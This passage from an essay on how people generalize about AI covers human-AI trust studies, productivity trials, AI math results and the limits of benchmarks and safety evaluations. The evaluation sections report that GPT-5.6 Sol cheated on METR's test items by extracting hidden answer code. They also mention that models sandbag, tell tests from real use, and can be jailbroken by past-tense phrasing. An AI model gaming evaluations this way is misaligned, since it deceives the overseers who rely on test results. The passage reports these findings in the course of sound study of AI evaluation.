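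Some of the harshness towards algorithms might disappear as people get used to them. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) looked at the role of convention in two studies with 1,199 participants, reported in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. When a person does a job that people have always done, an error may seem like ordinary bad luck. If an algorithm has just replaced that person, the same error may look like the result of a bad decision to change. An office where everyone has used AI for years would then react differently to the same errors than one that started last month.

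### From one system to others

Algorithm aversion concerns people's opinion of the system that made an error. Longoni and colleagues asked whether a failure also damages people's opinion of other systems. Their 13 preregistered studies had 3,724 participants in total and dealt mainly with government services.

Longoni and colleagues used the real case of a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 to 32 hours a week after the state let an algorithm recalculate it. Some participants read this story, and others read a version in which a person made the decision. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or a person, in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong too. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The researchers found gaps of about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among people with a background in computing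 or high technology. They call the effect *algorithmic transference*.

Their explanation is that people think algorithms are more alike than people are. When asked directly, participants rated algorithms that do such work as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than people who do it (4.46). Statistically, this difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in predicted failures. But participants rated similarity after making their prediction, so some may have chosen a rating to justify it. The effect did not vary with participants' scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI and algorithms.

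An experiment that varied how similar the algorithms seemed supports the explanation more strongly. Some participants read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have little in common.

| Information about similarity | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The systems differ greatly | 4.64 | 4.45 |

With this information, the gap between algorithms and people was no longer significant. If participants had merely disliked algorithms or held them to a higher standard, the information should not have removed the gap. However, the instruction told participants that it would be hard to group the algorithms together at all, which is close to telling them what to answer. A vendor who mentions in passing that its product differs from a rival's should expect a smaller effect.

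The result is consistent with the older island experiment, in which students generalized from one case when they assumed that all members of a kind were alike. It also suggests that this assumption is easy to change, at least while someone is answering a question.

The gap also disappeared when participants learned that a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help. This result is weaker evidence about how alike people think algorithms are, because adding a human check changes the system. Anyone who expects that person to catch some of the algorithm's errors should predict fewer wrong decisions, however alike they think algorithms are.

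Every group in the main-text studies read about a failure. The studies therefore show that people expect more errors from another algorithm than from another person after a failure, but not how much of this expectation the failure caused. In several studies, participants learned that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong on average. That figure covered the whole system, so participants could still have assumed that algorithms do worse than people. The table suggests they did not, because the algorithm's rating fell once participants heard that the systems differed.

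Participants also often read that most of the algorithm's calculations had been wrong. One bad official in Michigan is weak evidence about officials in Ohio, but if a state uses an algorithm that gets most cases wrong, that could also be evidence about how states buy and test software. Some transfer would then be sensible even if the algorithms had nothing in common.

The effect could discourage people from seeking help from agencies that use algorithms. Some participants read about a failure by an algorithm, and others read about the same failure by a person. Those in the first group said they were less willing to apply for benefits or consumer protection from an agency that used an algorithm than those in the second group were to apply to one that used a person. The services were hypothetical, and the researchers measured stated intentions rather than real applications.

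*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found a similar pattern in moral judgments. In its first study, 720 participants read about an office assistant, described as either a chatbot or a human, that deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. The assistant's behaviour made participants think worse of that kind of assistant in general, and this effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

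The second study named the assistant Ezal and asked 684 participants how likely AIs in general and humans in general are to act immorally, on a seven-point scale. The rating of AIs in general was 2.51 when Ezal was an AI that behaved normally and 3.61 when it sabotaged the work. When Ezal was human, the rating of humans in general hardly changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. Bad behaviour raised the rating of the AI Ezal itself by 2.79 points, so the rating of AIs in general rose about 40% as much.

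Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but it could arise without any unfairness because people have much more experience with humans than with AI. Everyone has met thousands of people, so they learn almost nothing about humanity from one more wrongdoer. Most people know only a few AI systems. In the beta-binomial formula, a + b is very large for a person's opinion of humans and small for their opinion of AI, so the same observation should change their opinion of AI much more. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people have too little experience with AI to hold stable views, but they did not test this or any other explanation. Their story was also about sabotage, so the results do not show how people would react to an honest mistake.

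*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) describes a survey experiment that comes closer to measuring judgments of competence. It tested whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people avoid other, unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues report that it made people less willing to use the others. This is a short conference paper, so it is weaker evidence than the series by Longoni and colleagues.

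All three teams studied the spread of bad impressions. Few studies have tested whether a brilliant performance by one AI system leads people to expect too much of others, although that error could harm a buyer at least as much. If the lawyer tries the best available model at home and is impressed, she may trust the much weaker one built into her firm's document software.

### When transfer between systems is reasonable

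Longoni and colleagues think the transfer they observed is probably unwarranted, because government agencies hire different contractors or develop their own systems. This reasoning is fair for two benefit calculators, but many commercial AI products run on models from a small number of developers, and two products with different names may use the same model.

Suppose a fifth of all models often invent citations in legal work, and the lawyer discovers that one assistant does. If a rival assistant uses an unrelated model, the chance that it has the same fault is still 20%. If it uses the same model, and neither product adds anything that affects citations, the chance is 100%. If she thinks the two products are as likely to share a model as to use unrelated ones, she should put the chance at 60%. She can therefore be right to trust the second product much less after its competitor fails, even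 if she has never tried it.

Two products that share a model can behave differently. One may search a legal database and check every citation before it shows an answer, while the other shows whatever the model writes. A lawyer who sees one product fail should expect the same failure from the other only if it probably comes from a part they share. A misread clause is likely to come from the model, but an outdated statute may come from one vendor's database.

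Unrelated developers can also produce models with the same weakness, because they train them on similar text with similar methods. Several leading chatbots gave Weeraman the same silly answer about walking to the repair shop. People are partly right to think of AI systems as alike in faults of this kind.

A product's name can mislead in the opposite direction. The same assistant may use a fast, cheap model for one question and a slower, stronger one for the next, and its developer may replace both within months. If the lawyer saw the assistant fail last year, a rival product that still runs on the model it used then may now be more likely to repeat the failure than the assistant is.

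## Evidence from workplaces and public claims about AI

In laboratory experiments, researchers can ask people what they believe about an AI system before and after each of its answers. Workplace studies mostly record how well people do their jobs with AI, so readers have to guess at the beliefs behind the results. People who make public claims about AI state their beliefs directly, but they often don't publish the evidence needed to judge them.

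### Consultants and a case designed to defeat GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and his colleagues (published version 2026), describes the experiment that gave the jagged frontier its name. In the experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group each did one of two assignments, either without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in using it.

The first assignment was 18 small jobs involved in inventing a new shoe and bringing it to market. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of these jobs than those without it, worked about 25% faster and got much better marks for quality. The second assignment was to recommend which of a clothing company's brands deserved investment, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed it so that the spreadsheet looked complete but the interviews contained details that changed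 the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4, an average difference of 19 percentage points.

Most consultants did not copy a wrong answer. The drop from 84% to 65% correct would mean that 23% followed GPT-4, if it always recommended the wrong brand and everyone who ignored it did as well as the group without AI. The share who followed it was probably higher, since GPT-4 may sometimes have been right.

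This result is consistent with overgeneralizing but doesn't show it. Different consultants did the two assignments, so nobody in the second group had just watched GPT-4 excel at the first. The performance figures also don't measure how likely the consultants thought GPT-4 was to be right about the brands. They may have trusted it because it had worked well for them on other tasks, but they may also have wanted to save effort or found its argument convincing. Some evidence supports the last explanation, because graders gave the AI users' recommendations higher marks for quality even when the chosen brand was wrong. The trained consultants did worse than the untrained ones, so the training evidently did not teach them to recognize a case GPT-4 would get wrong.

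### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In METR's early 2025 trial, sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

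The developers were wrong afterwards about work they had already done, so their error wasn't an overgeneralization as defined here. It was an easy mistake to make, because each developer did about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI, and did each task only once. Programming tasks vary so much in length that nobody could sense from seven or eight of them how long the same work would have taken without AI. The error still matters for generalizing, since a developer who remembers slow sessions as fast ones will base later conclusions on that memory.

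METR also asked outside experts for forecasts, and these come closer to overgeneralizing because the experts used what they knew about AI in other settings to judge work they had not seen. Economists predicted that AI would cut the developers' time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Earlier research gave them some grounds for optimism. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) lists several earlier studies in which AI made people more productive, including in software development. The experts could therefore have been badly wrong without having misread the evidence.

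Readers can also overgeneralize from the trial in the other direction. A conclusion that AI slows programmers down would rest on 16 people working on code they already knew extremely well. METR warned that the result might not hold for other developers or later tools.

In February 2026 METR reported on a second round with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now finished their tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these figures unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers admitted holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the results understate its benefit. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it couldn't say by how much, and it began redesigning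 the experiment.

### What a wrong belief could cost

Qi and Wang cite METR's first trial as one motivation for their mathematical model of what happens when workers misjudge AI. In the model, a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project. More effort makes a project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly can safely put less effort into each project and take on more of them.

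A worker who overestimates the AI checks its work too little, so a better AI can lead to worse results. Suppose an assistant's drafts are right 70% of the time, and a worker who checks every draft corrects nine in ten of the wrong ones. Then 97% of the finished documents are right. After an upgrade, 80% of the drafts are right, but the worker thinks they are nearly perfect and stops checking, so only 80% of the finished documents are right. She then produces fewer correct documents than before unless she finishes at least 21% more documents in total. A worker who underestimates the AI still gains from the upgrade, but less than she could, because she spends time on checks that are no longer worthwhile.

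The model shows how much harm a wrong belief can do, but not how many workers hold one. Surveys that Qi and Wang cite suggest many people make little use of the tools they have. In a 2026 report by the software company WalkMe, 54% of workers had bypassed AI and done a task by hand in the previous month, and another 33% had not used AI at all. In another survey, 62% of employees called AI significantly overhyped, while 86% admitted they weren't using it to its full potential. Some of these people may have given up on AI after one bad answer. Others may have correctly concluded that it didn't help with their work. The surveys don't show how common each reason is.

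### Users who decide that AI can or can't

Studies of people using chatbots give more direct evidence of overgeneralizing. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues asked ten people who were not AI experts to improve a cooking chatbot by rewriting its instructions. Participants experimented unsystematically and tended to generalize from single attempts. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) describe earlier research in which people tended to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something. They also cite experimental evidence that people usually overestimate AI agents, but underestimate them if their first experiences reveal weaknesses.

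Deciding that a system either can or can't do something works poorly when the system succeeds only some of the time. If a chatbot follows an instruction in 60% of conversations, 40% of users who try it once will conclude that it can't follow the instruction, and the rest will conclude that it can. The 2023 study had ten participants, so it can show that people reason this way but not how common this reasoning is.

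Seymour and colleagues interviewed 20 people as they used Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a trip to a city. The participants were mostly young, and all were recruited through one university. When Copilot didn't return what they wanted, they often blamed their own wording. Like the auditors who treated every error as unique, someone who always does this will never count a failure against the system, which is the opposite of dismissing it after one bad answer.

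Participants also relied on the sources that Copilot cited, usually without opening them. One had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. When the interviewer prompted her to look at a cited website, it was about "Sage and Thyme", a training course on how to talk to people in distress. She still thought the answer was right because it sounded logical, though she began to have doubts. Seymour and colleagues suggest that participants trusted citations because the ones they had seen at university were nearly always accurate. This looks like human projection, since a student who cites a source has normally seen it. But the explanation is an interpretation of interviews, and the researchers did not measure how often participants expected a citation to be wrong.

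### How many problems did the model try?

Some of the most striking public examples of AI competence in 2026 came from mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the accompanying files included statistics on the number of problems attempted. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported.

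The model therefore made some progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems, or about 9%. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. A mathematician who wonders whether the model could solve her own problem should start from roughly 6%, if her problem resembles the 4,000, rather than from the impression that 372 successes give.

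Human mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so a 6% success rate is not a sign of weakness. The rate also mostly reflects single attempts, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The most famous result in the release was an exception. It is a 199-page proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, stay out of part of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, and they infer that it took far more computing. The proof is therefore little evidence of what the model does with a single prompt.

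Counting failed attempts also raises the cost of each result. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total comes to about 32 hours, or $1,100 to $11,000, for each of the 372 results.

The number of problems attempted is much less certain for an earlier announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing, or $200 each. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) later passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get them. If that were true and the failures cost as much as the successes, each solution would have cost about $10,000. Leech and colleagues mention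 a success rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Success rates on different lists are hard to compare because one list may contain easier problems, so the fall from 45% to 9% is not evidence that the model had become worse.

The day after the October release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate. The figure of 4,000 largely resolves that complaint. He also objected that the results gave no idea how well the system's ability would carry over to other fields. This objection is stronger, since all 722 manuscripts are about mathematics, but "no idea" is too strong because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others.

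### Is AI mainly good at counterexamples?

As AI solved more problems, some people explained its success by saying it was mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample can refute a general claim, and a fast machine can try many candidates. A few well-known cases in which AI found a counterexample could easily make this explanation seem obvious.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder, tested the claim that counterexamples make up a larger share of AI's mathematical results than of people's, using a list of open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the results by AI, compared with a quarter of the results by humans over the previous decade, which does not support the claim. Leech and colleagues count a similar share in OpenAI's October results, most of which concern less famous problems,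 with 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21%.

The comparison with humans is essential. If four fifths of all open conjectures were true, a system with no preference for either proofs or counterexamples would produce mostly proofs, so a one-fifth share of counterexamples would not by itself show that AI is worse at finding them. The ranked list is too short to show that AI is worse at counterexamples than people are. If it contained 60 AI results, for example, a one-fifth share would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That would still be precise enough to reject the idea that most AI results are counterexamples.

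The list shows that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year. The 32% rate is much higher than OpenAI's 9%, but it combines many attempts by several groups. It is a better guide than OpenAI's figure to how fast famous problems are being resolved, but a worse one to what one run of one model will do.

Other generalizations about AI and mathematics did not last long either. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on the problems of Paul Erdős, and that mathematicians were studying what made these unusual. Two months later, OpenAI's results covered most broad areas of mathematics, so it would have been reasonable but wrong to suspect that the successes would stay confined to Erdős problems. Only a few years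 ago, djbinder recalls, people were mocking leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply. They were right about those models, but anyone who concluded that language models would never do serious mathematics was generalizing from that failure to systems that did not yet exist.

### From mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a much larger conclusion from these successes. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

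The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil estimated a chance of about 20% that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He and Patel therefore disagree mainly about how likely Patel's forecast is.

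Patel's inference has considerable support. In July 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt listed obstacles that might be keeping AI from doing high-quality research on its own, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thought many of them also kept AI out of other jobs. He warned against reading too much into recent progress, but allowed that some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome. If AI overcame them in mathematics by getting better at planning and staying consistent, it should now be better at AI research too.

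But AI may have got past some of them because mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a formal proof with certainty and little computation, which gives developers a clear reward to train on. Some parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster, are also easy to check, but others, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, are not. METR's finding that models wrote software well but designed no useful evaluations is a small piece of evidence that models do better on work that is easy to check.

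In 2025 work with Matthew Barnett and others at Epoch AI, Erdil had given reasons to doubt a sudden takeoff. One is that research involves much more than abstract reasoning. Another is that AI research needs experiments, which need scarce computing power. Suppose a project spends 40% of its time on thinking and programming and 60% waiting for experiments to finish. If AI did all the thinking and programming instantly, the project would still take 60% as long, so it would go only about 1.7 times as fast. A mathematician with a proof assistant faces no comparable wait. Patel's side replies that better researchers would need fewer or smaller experiments, so the 60% would shrink too. How much it would shrink is probably the most important point in dispute, and solving more conjectures will not settle it.

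The reasoning about effective sample size also applies here. When the conclusion is about another field, the 372 problems count as many items from a single task. On 20 November, a week after Patel's essay, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. This was perhaps the greatest mathematical result of the year, but someone who already knew how strong AI was in mathematics would have learned little from it about how strong AI would be in AI research.

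The advance in mathematics should change a person's forecast more if it would have been unlikely in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where each ability needs its own work. Suppose someone thinks this world is as likely as the "deep" world, where a single ability underlies the others, and that the advance was certain in the deep world. If it had a 60% chance in the contingent world, because proofs are so easy to check, their confidence in the deep world should rise from 50% to 62.5%. If it had only a 10% chance there, their confidence should rise to 91%. Patel and Erdil could agree on every fact about mathematics and still disagree about how likely the advance would have been in the contingent world.

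Evidence from more fields would help show how well AI's progress in mathematics predicts its progress in AI research. Researchers could list fields without regard to how well AI does in them, and record how long AI took in each to get from answering exam questions to matching the best experts. If the delay was similar across fields, including those where results are hard to check, a forecast for AI research based on mathematics would be much more reliable. If AI advanced quickly only in fields where results are easy to check, the forecast would hold at most for the parts of AI research where results are also easy to check.

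AI companies could also test the conclusion directly. They could choose research questions at random from their own projects, give them to AI systems and to human teams with the same computing budget, and publish all the results, including the failures. Repeating this with half and with twice the budget would show how much limited computing holds back a capable AI researcher. A few dozen such projects would provide better evidence about Patel's forecast than another thousand theorems.

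## How published AI evaluations move from samples to claims

Many evaluators don't test an AI system themselves. They read a published evaluation, in which a laboratory, a testing company or a group of researchers has already drawn a conclusion from a sample of answers. Suppose the lawyer's firm reads that an assistant is ready for legal work because it is strong at legal reasoning. To reach that conclusion, someone marked its answers to a set of items, combined the marks into a score, treated the score as a measure of legal reasoning ability, and then decided how useful that ability is in a law firm. The conclusion can go beyond the evidence at any of these steps, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell where it did.

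### From ten robot tasks to a headline

The humanoid robot test by Artificial Analysis has ten tasks, with ten scenes for each. Three of its four skill groups have three tasks each, and the fourth, mobility, has one.

Artificial Analysis gave each item 100 points for full success and fewer for partial progress. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 71.0 and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 57.5. If only full successes count, the averages are 61 and 43, so partial credit narrows the gap from 18 points to 13.5. Partial credit helps a researcher track progress, but someone who wants the dishes done will care only about full successes.

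The article's opening summary gives the scores to one decimal place, without margins of error. This omission matters little for ranking two models that faced the same ten tasks, but more for a claim about household and industrial work in general. Because the 100 episodes are related, they provide only as much evidence for that claim as far fewer independent episodes would.

The summary then moves from scores to abilities, and concludes that "some skills are already mature, while others are missing from every model". Walking is one of the mature skills, since every model got the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but this was a single task with a simulated robot. The weak skills include loading the dishwasher, where the models got five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes, and doing the laundry, where they got nothing into the machine.

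Artificial Analysis opens the article with its broadest claim, that leading models are now good enough at programming to operate in the real world. The test was run in simulation, so it can't establish that, although the firm had tested models on real robot arms a month earlier. The claim is also vague enough to be true of a model that plays the toy piano perfectly but can't do the laundry. The article is more exact elsewhere, where it describes the test as a research preview and explains what counts as success on each task.

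### Doubtful scores

Even the first step, turning results on test items into a score, can require a lot of judgment. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software items before the model's release, and the model often cheated. On one item, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and warned that the resulting time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

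How an evaluator scores cheating can change a model's result considerably. Suppose a model passes 60 out of 100 items but cheated on 20 of those 60. It scores 60% if the evaluator accepts those 20 passes, 40% if she counts them as failures, and 50% if she excludes those items. A reader who sees only one of these scores wouldn't know that the others were possible.

The format of the answers can also affect a score. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of the rankings with those from an older project, HELM. The average correlation between the two sets of rankings was only 0.25 on four benchmarks that required a short answer matching the key exactly, compared with 0.74 on ten others. The likely reason for the lower correlation is that HELM put worked examples in its prompts, while Desai and colleagues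 did not. Only three models appeared in both projects, so both correlations are rough.

### Construct validity

Evaluators next infer a named ability from the score. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it names. GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. Its creators said that the difficulty came from reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the problems test reasoning only in this setting and mixed with other skills.

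*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, using GSM8K as an example. Twenty-nine experts recorded how the benchmarks' creators had defined the ability being tested, chosen the items and supported their claims.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78.2% |
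| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Only 7.0% of the benchmarks drew all their items at random. More than half used items picked deliberately to cover a defined range, which can be sensible when rare cases matter, but a score of 80% on such items doesn't estimate the success rate on any particular body of work. The 12.3% that relied entirely on easily available data are more worrying. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from AIME, the competition that appeared in the jaggedness index. Entrants can't use calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a good score would not predict how a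 model handles more difficult numbers.

The choice of item difficulty also affects the score. In a January note, METR (2026) says that it and most other benchmark developers mostly create items that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. A model that scores 40% on such a benchmark may handle nearly everything that ordinary users ask of it.

The shares in the table are approximate. Two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference, and everything since 2024.

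Desai and colleagues used benchmark scores to check validity. Models should rank more similarly on two benchmarks that measure the same ability than on two that measure different abilities. After dropping eight benchmarks with technical problems or too little difference between models, they found that knowledge and reasoning benchmarks failed this test, because models ranked about as similarly across the two groups as within each. A company that reports a high "reasoning" score and a high "knowledge" score may therefore be giving its customers the same evidence twice.

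Safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked models quite differently, so a good result on one was weak evidence about performance on another. The scoring method was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the ability they were supposed to measure.

One item in BBQ, a popular test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

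These correlations don't establish what a benchmark measures. Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor that makes strong models good at most things, so knowledge and reasoning could be separate abilities that developers happen to improve together. Weak correlations between bias benchmarks could mean that "bias" covers several unrelated faults, each of which has a good test. In either case, a reader can't use the label alone to predict results on another test that shares it.

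### From an ability to a use

A test can measure an ability well and still be a poor predictor of what happens when people use the system. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. In one study they describe, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another, models with strong scores on medical benchmarks gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Bengio and colleagues don't give the rate of these answers, which makes the second result less informative, since nearly any system would give some bad answers in that many interactions.

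Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of the index. A firm that assumed the top-ranked models were as good as its staff would therefore have been wrong in Epoch AI's case. However, Epoch AI is only one employer, its work is unusual, and a model can fall short of an employee and still be very useful.

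Applying results from one kind of work to another can be even less reliable. According to METR's January note, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software work.

Buyers are sometimes told what a system can do in use without being shown any test that supports the claim. For *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) visited an American emergency call centre that had begun to translate text messages automatically. The supplier advertised 55 languages, and promotional material told residents that they could text 911 in their native language, but the supplier had given the centre's staff no evaluation data.

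Two of the visitors tried the system in Arabic and Nepali, and both ran into trouble. For Arabic, it was meant to handle only the formal standard language, which people rarely use in text messages. For Nepali, it recognized only the Devanagari script, while most local speakers text in Latin letters. Two testers would normally be too few to say much about a system's reliability, but they were enough here because the failures came from known limits that would affect most messages in those languages. The advertised number of languages included every language the software accepts, and residents could easily have taken it as a promise that the software would understand their messages.

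### Safety tests that find nothing

Evaluators who test for dangerous behaviour often report that they saw none. Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and gets no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the failure rate on such requests could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 dangerous answers per million requests. Even if the rate is one in a million, a million such requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer.

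A test that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate for other kinds of request. Bengio and colleagues mention that people have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. When a model can do this, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will respond even to identical requests in real use.

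In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from a test without failures. A model's answers to the same request vary, so each request has a probability of producing the bad behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*. In a test that tries each request once, a request that produces the behaviour once in a thousand tries will usually look the same as one that never does. An evaluator who estimates the probability for every request can see how likely the worst ones were to produce the behaviour.

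Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability grows in a fairly regular way with the number of requests. Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of that probability shrinks towards zero by about the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 requests should have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. An attacker who finds that last request and repeats it 60 times will probably succeed. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extended it.

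One forecasting method was tested on older Claude models, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across the sizes tested, forecasts for the single worst request were that close 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and these were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

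A factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin. If the forecast is 1%, the true rate could be 0.1% or 10%, and some forecasts missed by much more. Still, a developer learns more from such a forecast than from "no failures in 900 requests". The method's main weakness is that it assumes real requests will come from the same source as the test requests, while attackers change their approach when one fails. Jones and colleagues also checked it only up to hundreds of thousands of requests, and popular models handle billions a day. They think the trend would continue, but nobody can check that before a release.

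### Failures that the test caused

A test can also make a system look less able than it is. *Elicitation* means getting a system to show what it can do, for example by giving it suitable instructions, tools and enough time. An evaluator who does too little elicitation and concludes that the system lacks an ability makes the same kind of error as the lawyer who dismissed an assistant after one bad answer.

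Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a certain job. If half of all capable models would fail with her hasty set-up, a failure should lower that estimate only to 33%. If she has prepared well enough that only one capable model in ten would fail, a failure should lower it to 9%. Repeating the hasty test a hundred times would not help much, because the same bad set-up would affect every run.

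Before the main test, METR tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose the software that runs the model as an agent and to fix failures unrelated to ability. After the main test, METR checks whether the model's token budget was large enough.

The robot test shows how easily evaluators can turn a result into a claim of inability. Artificial Analysis describes its set-up as the simplest experiment it has designed for this purpose, and each model had only five practice episodes per task. The models never completed the laundry task in 90 episodes, which is strong evidence that they can't do it with this set-up. It is weaker evidence that the skill is "missing", since they might succeed with 50 practice episodes or better tools. They loaded the dishwasher successfully in five of 90 episodes, or about 6%, which is poor but shows that at least one model can sometimes do it.

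A safety test is reassuring when the model fails at a dangerous task, so a test that doesn't draw out the model's full ability can make it look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues add that models in experiments have sometimes done worse in an evaluation than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so the companies released the models with additional safeguards. They took this suitably cautious step without needing to show that the models were dangerous, because the tests had not shown them to be safe.

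### What evaluators say in reply

Evaluators know most of this, but cost is one reason they don't do better. The METR note calls building items and paying people to attempt them "super expensive". METR's main set had only about 230 items, and METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take around 300 very different items for each range of task lengths. Almost none of those items could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would come out as zero.

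Speed is another problem. A METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. METR published an expanded set of items in January 2026, but reported in February that the best models already passed almost all of them (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had published no time horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5. Kinniment and colleagues did not present the version with longer items until November. Companies also have a reason to hurry, because delaying a release for more tests may lose them customers to a rival.

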